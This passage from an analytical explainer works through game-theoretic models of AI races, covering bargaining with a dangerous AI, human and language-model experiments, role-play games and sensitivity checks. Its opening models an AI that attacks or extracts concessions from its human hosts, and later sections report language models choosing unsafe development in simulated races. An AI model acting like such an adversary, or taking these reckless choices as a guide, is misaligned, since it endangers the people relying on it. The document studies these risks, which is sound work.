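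A separate peace with the attacker is riskier still. When the cost of an attack is 0.20, the victims stand together and nobody attacks. Suppose the second victim then signs a non-aggression treaty that raises the attacker's cost of attacking it to 0.30. If the first victim is attacked, the second now estimates its own chance of being attacked at 51 percent, below the 60 percent threshold for helping, and stays out. The chance of an attack rises from 0 to 96 percent for the first victim and from 0 to 49 percent for the second, which signed the treaty to protect itself. A laboratory that negotiated its own truce with a dangerous AI could put itself in the same position.

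Rival hosts can remedy their weak position by bargaining together. In Illustration 1, two hosts that do so recover their 50, or 25 each. But either could then privately offer the AI 60 and keep 40. Because the AI would accept any offer above 50, a host that broke ranks could keep almost 50 instead of 25, so the hosts need a penalty of at least 25 for separate deals. Hosts that are companies also need a way to agree on terms without breaking antitrust law.

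Hard bargaining can also lead to conflict, because whatever the hosts gain reduces the value of peace to the AI. Suppose that value falls from 3000 to 2000. In Illustration 2, an attack on a single defender is worth 3000 to the AI, so it now attacks. An attack on two independent defenders is worth only 1800, so peace holds. Hosts that negotiate together therefore have more reason than before to keep their defences separate, and a merger that also combined their security systems could undo what it gained in bargaining.

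Finally, whoever bargains for the hosts may not bargain for everyone else. Mohseni computes an example in which 5 percent of the population controls what the AI depends on. This elite stays better off than it was before AI, even if the AI cares nothing for people, until the AI can produce 92 percent of its output alone. The rest of the population is in trouble much sooner. When the AI can produce half its output alone, they stay better off only if it gives human welfare a weight of at least 81 percent against its own goal. (The percentage depends on the units of the model, so the comparison with the elite matters more than the number.)

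Most of that gap comes from Mohseni's assumptions that ordinary people have less bargaining power than the elite and lose more in a conflict. If ordinary people had the elite's figures for both, they would need no goodwill from the AI at that point. The assumptions are plausible, since the AI can replace one worker with another more easily than it can replace the only supplier of its chips. A cartel of chip suppliers or governments might therefore regain human leverage over the AI but keep the gains for itself, unless the people it claimed to represent had some leverage over the cartel.

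## Check the model against experiments and simulations

Most of the payoffs in these models are guesses, and nobody can rerun a real race between laboratories to test them. Researchers have instead put people, language models and role-playing teams into artificial races and recorded what they did. Each kind of evidence helps check a different part of a model.

| | What a modeller can learn | What it leaves open |
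|---|---|---|
| **Experiments with people** | Whether people with known payoffs choose as the model predicts | Whether real laboratories and states have those payoffs |
| **Experiments with language models** | How particular AI systems choose, which matters if an AI is a player | How people or governments would choose |
| **Role-play games** | Which moves, players and events the model has left out | How likely any outcome is |

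### A race between paid volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played one race against another participant, with both in the role of a company. In every round, the two chose at the same time between safe development, which moved a company forward by 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it by 1.5. They also earned a small payoff each round:

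| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so the average was nine rounds. The company that was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies shared it. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A company that lost the race faced no setback.

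Suppose first that each company must choose one policy for the whole race. If *p* is the maximum risk, its average payoff over nine rounds is:

- 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 if both are safe;
- 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 if it is safe and its rival is unsafe;
- (1 − *p*) × (100 + 9 × 2.4) = (1 − *p*) × 121.6 if it is unsafe and its rival is safe;
- (1 − *p*) × (50 + 9 × 2) = (1 − *p*) × 68 if both are unsafe.

Mutual safety is an equilibrium if 59 ≥ (1 − *p*) × 121.6, which requires *p* to be at least about 0.515. Mutual racing is an equilibrium if (1 − *p*) × 68 ≥ 5.4, which requires *p* to be at most about 0.921. Racing is the only equilibrium when *p* is below 0.515, and safety is the only one when *p* is above 0.921. Between these values both are equilibria, and the game is a stag hunt. The stag hunt's attack threshold, with racing in place of attack, can be calculated from the same payoffs.

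| Maximum risk | Equilibria | A company should race if it thinks its rival's chance of racing is | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | Racing only | Anything | 64% |
| **60%** | Racing or safety | Above 32% | 56% |
| **90%** | Racing or safety | Above 97% | 56% |

The results fit the benchmark poorly. In the 10 percent group, participants made safe choices more than a third of the time, although racing was the better policy against any rival. The 56 percent rate of unsafe choices in the middle group is easier to explain, since anyone who expected about half of all rivals to race had good reason to race too. In the 90 percent group, participants made unsafe choices just as often as in the middle group, although a company should have been safe unless it was almost certain that its rival would race.

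Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that people would act more safely at 90 percent risk than at 60 percent. They added the 10 percent group later, after seeing that behaviour differed from their original model. People in that group acted unsafely significantly more often, but the comparison is weakened by differences in how and when the groups were formed. The researchers recruited the three groups at different times, and South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group. Nationality did not predict choices in their regressions, but the level of risk did not either.

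### When companies can react

The benchmark is also too simple, because participants could change course in any round. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore added two strategies that copy the rival's previous move, one starting safe and the other unsafe.

A rival can then easily beat a company that is always safe. If the rival is unsafe just once in a nine-round race, it finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. Even in the 90 percent group, its risk of a setback is only 10 percent, so it expects about 99, compared with 59 if it had stayed safe. Always being safe is therefore not an equilibrium in any of the three groups. At 10 and 60 percent, the equilibria are to be unsafe throughout or to start unsafe and then copy the rival. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy the rival.

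This larger model did even worse at first. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that if players strongly favour the strategies that pay best, the model predicts unsafe choices 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time in the three groups. Fernández Domingos and Han got closer to the data by adding a lot of noise. In their best-fitting version, a player that compares itself with another earning 50 units more has only a 62 percent chance of copying that player. So much noise may describe people well, but it also makes the model harder to prove wrong.

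### What predicted unsafe choices

The rival's previous move best predicted whether a player would make an unsafe move. In the simpler regressions, an unsafe move by the rival more than doubled the odds that the player would make one in the next round, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. Players who started unsafe also tended to be unsafe later, though this link was weaker. Their appetite for risk, which the researchers measured with a separate gamble, did not predict whether they made unsafe moves.

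The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the simplest regression that includes race position, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafely, though the effect was not significant at the usual level. A lead was associated with safer choices only in a regression with more terms, and only among players who had chosen safely in the previous round. Among players who had just chosen unsafely, a bigger lead was associated with more unsafe choices. One possible reason is that people who often choose unsafely are also the ones who get ahead.

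The researchers planned the test of appetite for risk in advance, but not the analyses behind the other findings. Each choice also depends on the whole race so far, so the regressions cannot show that a rival's move caused the response.

Even so, the results give some support to models in which firms observe and respond to each other, such as Fudenberg and Koh's, over models in which each firm chooses once. They are much weaker evidence about catastrophe, because the setback hits only the winner. A careful company that loses the race is not harmed by its rival's recklessness. The participants were also individuals playing for a few pounds, with no board, investors or regulator.

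### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues put seven language models into the same race, each playing against itself. Over the first five rounds, they were unsafe at very different rates:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 17% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 22% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 33% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 54% |
| **People** | 56% |
| **Three Gemini models** | 73–83% |

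GPT-5.4-nano is not a good substitute for people, because it played differently from them. Its averages were similar to theirs, but this was close to a coincidence. Pham and colleagues compared 760 players' histories with eleven common patterns of moves. People used all eleven, while more than half of GPT-5.4-nano's histories matched none of them. The rival's previous move accounted for 48 percent of the weight in a statistical model that predicted people's choices, but only 7 percent in the one for GPT-5.4-nano.

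Claude Opus 5 acted unsafely in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10 percent and in almost none when the risk was high. This matches what the two-policy benchmark recommends to companies that trust each other. A modeller who tested the benchmark only on Claude Opus 5 would therefore conclude that it works well, although it fails badly when tested on people.

Instructions also influenced the models far more than temperament influenced people. When Pham and colleagues described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, unsafe choices rose by 51 to 98 percentage points. A simulation with a "cautious government" may therefore test little more than how models respond to the word "cautious".

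It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. The seven newer models may do much better, but a model can make a plausible sequence of moves without following the game.

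In races with three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither rate rises or falls steadily as companies are added. Even a steady trend would be hard to interpret, because adding companies both increases the number of rivals and lowers the payoff from being safe, and these races cannot separate the two effects. Each round, the companies divide a benefit of 4 in proportion to their speed, and each safe company loses 1. If every company is safe, each gains 1 per round in a race of two but loses 0.2 in a race of five.

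### How the wording changes the answer

Other experiments use written dilemmas. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 language models 1,535 scenarios based on known AI risks. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Each scenario has the structure of one of six standard games, and each model played both sides. The models reached the best joint outcome 61 percent of the time across all games, 57 percent in stag hunts and 47 percent in prisoner's dilemmas. Here too, the averages conceal large differences between models. In prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus reached that outcome 98 percent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 percent.

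The effects of wording matter more than these scores for anyone checking a payoff table. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the models reached the best joint outcome about 11 percentage points less often in prisoner's dilemmas and games of chicken. When they removed the stories and left only the numbers, the models made the equilibrium choice in 91 percent of prisoner's dilemmas. Language models were presumably trained on many textbooks that solve such tables, so a language model's choice of the equilibrium in a bare table is very weak evidence that a laboratory would do the same.

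Cobben and colleagues also told the models about various remedies. A trusted mediator who privately recommends a move to each side improved joint outcomes the most, by 31 percentage points. But messages and binding contracts backfired in chicken, where each side wants the other to give way. Models often drove straight on when told that the other side would swerve, and head-on crashes rose from 6 percent to 26 percent with messages and 38 percent with contracts. A modeller should therefore know which game the players are in before recommending that they make promises.

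Language models are especially doubtful substitutes for governments. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) uses them to play the United States, Denmark, Greenland and Russia in a dispute over Greenland. The paper cautions that its country names identify prompts and are not claims about the real countries, and it has no human players for comparison. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) found systematic differences between models in simulated nuclear crises. If the outcome depends on which company's model plays the president, we cannot learn much about presidents from it. A model playing a government also has no legislature, courts or voters that might overrule it.

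These experiments are more useful when an AI is itself one of the players, or when governments rely on its advice. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* warns that if every adviser in a government used the same AI model, one view of geopolitics would dominate. However, the experiments' results apply only to the versions tested, which developers replace within months.

### Forty-three rounds of Intelligence Rising

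Role-play games give players far more freedom. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, played between 2020 and 2024. The game's four teams represent the United States, China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, every team commits to two policy actions it invents and divides its research effort among projects, without knowing what the others will do. Teams can keep their moves secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, partly by rolling dice.

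Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe several recurring patterns:

- Governments reacted late, and often worked on the problems of the last generation of AI while companies were building the next.
- Companies raced each other. They stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it themselves.
- Teams usually formed an American and a Chinese bloc, and the bloc that was behind often attacked near the end.
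- Governments often tried to take control of companies late in the game. China could nationalise them outright. The United States more often formed partnerships, in which the companies tended to keep the final say over deployment.
- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, and in those that did, somebody usually cheated.

No team ever delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, even though facilitators offered the choice in almost every game. (Real companies have been a little more careful about training, at least: OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some in autumn 2026.)

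The games are most useful for finding what a formal model has left out. In most of the race models discussed earlier, a laboratory keeps any lead it earns. In Intelligence Rising, one bloc was often ahead in research while the other was ahead in hacking, and a theft on the last turn could erase the research lead. The number of players also changed during play, which a model with a fixed list of players cannot represent. A Chinese company and its government often acted as one team from the start, whereas American companies joined their government later, if at all.

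### What the rules of the game put in

Some of these patterns come at least partly from the rules. The designers made companies race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early, so slow governments in the game are poor evidence that real ones will be slow. An American attempt to nationalise a company had to pass an extra check representing opposition in Congress or the courts, so the difference between the two countries reflects the facilitators' beliefs as well as the players' choices.

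The same three people helped to design the game, ran it and wrote about what happened. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions, and they mostly report that something happened "often" without giving a count. Many players worked in AI or were training to, and most sessions took place in Europe or North America. Even American players found it hard to switch between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one.

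Role play has modest support as a forecasting method. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) cites research in which groups that acted out a conflict predicted the real decisions much better than people who only imagined themselves in each role. The paper also found that players knew much less about the heads of AI laboratories than about presidents. Acting out a role may help people think through how decisions interact, but it cannot give them knowledge of the role that they lack.

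### Checking a model step by step

The two-company race can also show how to check a model before anyone relies on it. Take a maximum risk of 60 percent, and let each company choose one policy for the whole race:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Unsafe** | 48.6 | 27.2 |

Both racing and safety are equilibria. The first step is to vary one input at a time, with the others fixed, until that changes.

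| Input | Starting value | What changes the equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximum risk** | 60% | Below 51.5%, racing only; above 92.1%, safety only |
| **Prize** | 100 | Nothing |
| **Share of earnings lost in a setback** | 100% | Below 86%, racing only |
| **Round payoff, both safe** | 1 | Below −0.15, racing only |
| **Round payoff, unsafe against safe** | 2.4 | Above 5.3, racing only |
| **Round payoff, safe against unsafe** | 0.6 | Above 3.0, safety only |
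| **Round payoff, both unsafe** | 2 | Below −4.1, safety only |

The size of the prize makes no difference because a company that races alone keeps 40 percent of it on average, while one that shares it safely gets 50 percent. A modeller should therefore spend much more time estimating the risk than the prize, since a change of only 8.5 points in the risk could reverse the result.

Another useful check is to change which companies a setback hurts. If a setback wipes out both companies' earnings, and two unsafe companies together run the same risk as one, then a safe company facing a racer expects 2.2 instead of 5.4. The upper limit of 92.1 percent disappears, and mutual racing is an equilibrium at any risk below 100 percent.

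Adding a third company makes safety harder to sustain. Under the rules that Pham and colleagues used for larger races, three safe companies get 36.3 each. If only one of them races, at a maximum risk of 60 percent, it expects 0.4 × 115.4 = 46.2, because it wins the whole prize instead of a third. Safety is now an equilibrium only if the maximum risk is at least 68.5 percent, so at 60 percent all three race. By the same formulas, a company with no rivals would choose safety at any maximum risk above about 7 percent.

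Another check is to change the order of moves. If one of two companies commits publicly before the other chooses, the second does best to copy it, getting 59 instead of 48.6 after a safe commitment and 27.2 instead of 5.4 after an unsafe one. The first company can predict this, so it commits to safety. With three companies, moving in sequence doesn't help, because the last one races whatever the others have done. The commitment also fails between two companies if the second can be unsafe for a single round. The second company would then expect about 103 in a nine-round race, and the first would lose the prize.

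A final step is to write down what would count against the model before looking for evidence. The outcome of one race is not enough, since the two-company version is consistent with both safety and racing. The model does rule out a company racing when it believes its rival is less than 32 percent likely to race. To test that, researchers would have to ask players for their beliefs before each choice. Fernández Domingos and Han asked participants only after the race, in a written survey, what they had expected.

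The model also predicts that if there are effectively two real laboratories in the race, and one makes a binding and verified commitment to safety for the rest of it, the other will follow. If the other sees the commitment and keeps racing, the model is wrong about at least one of the payoffs, the number of players and the moves available to them. Anthropic's six-week delay in autumn 2026 is too short to test this.
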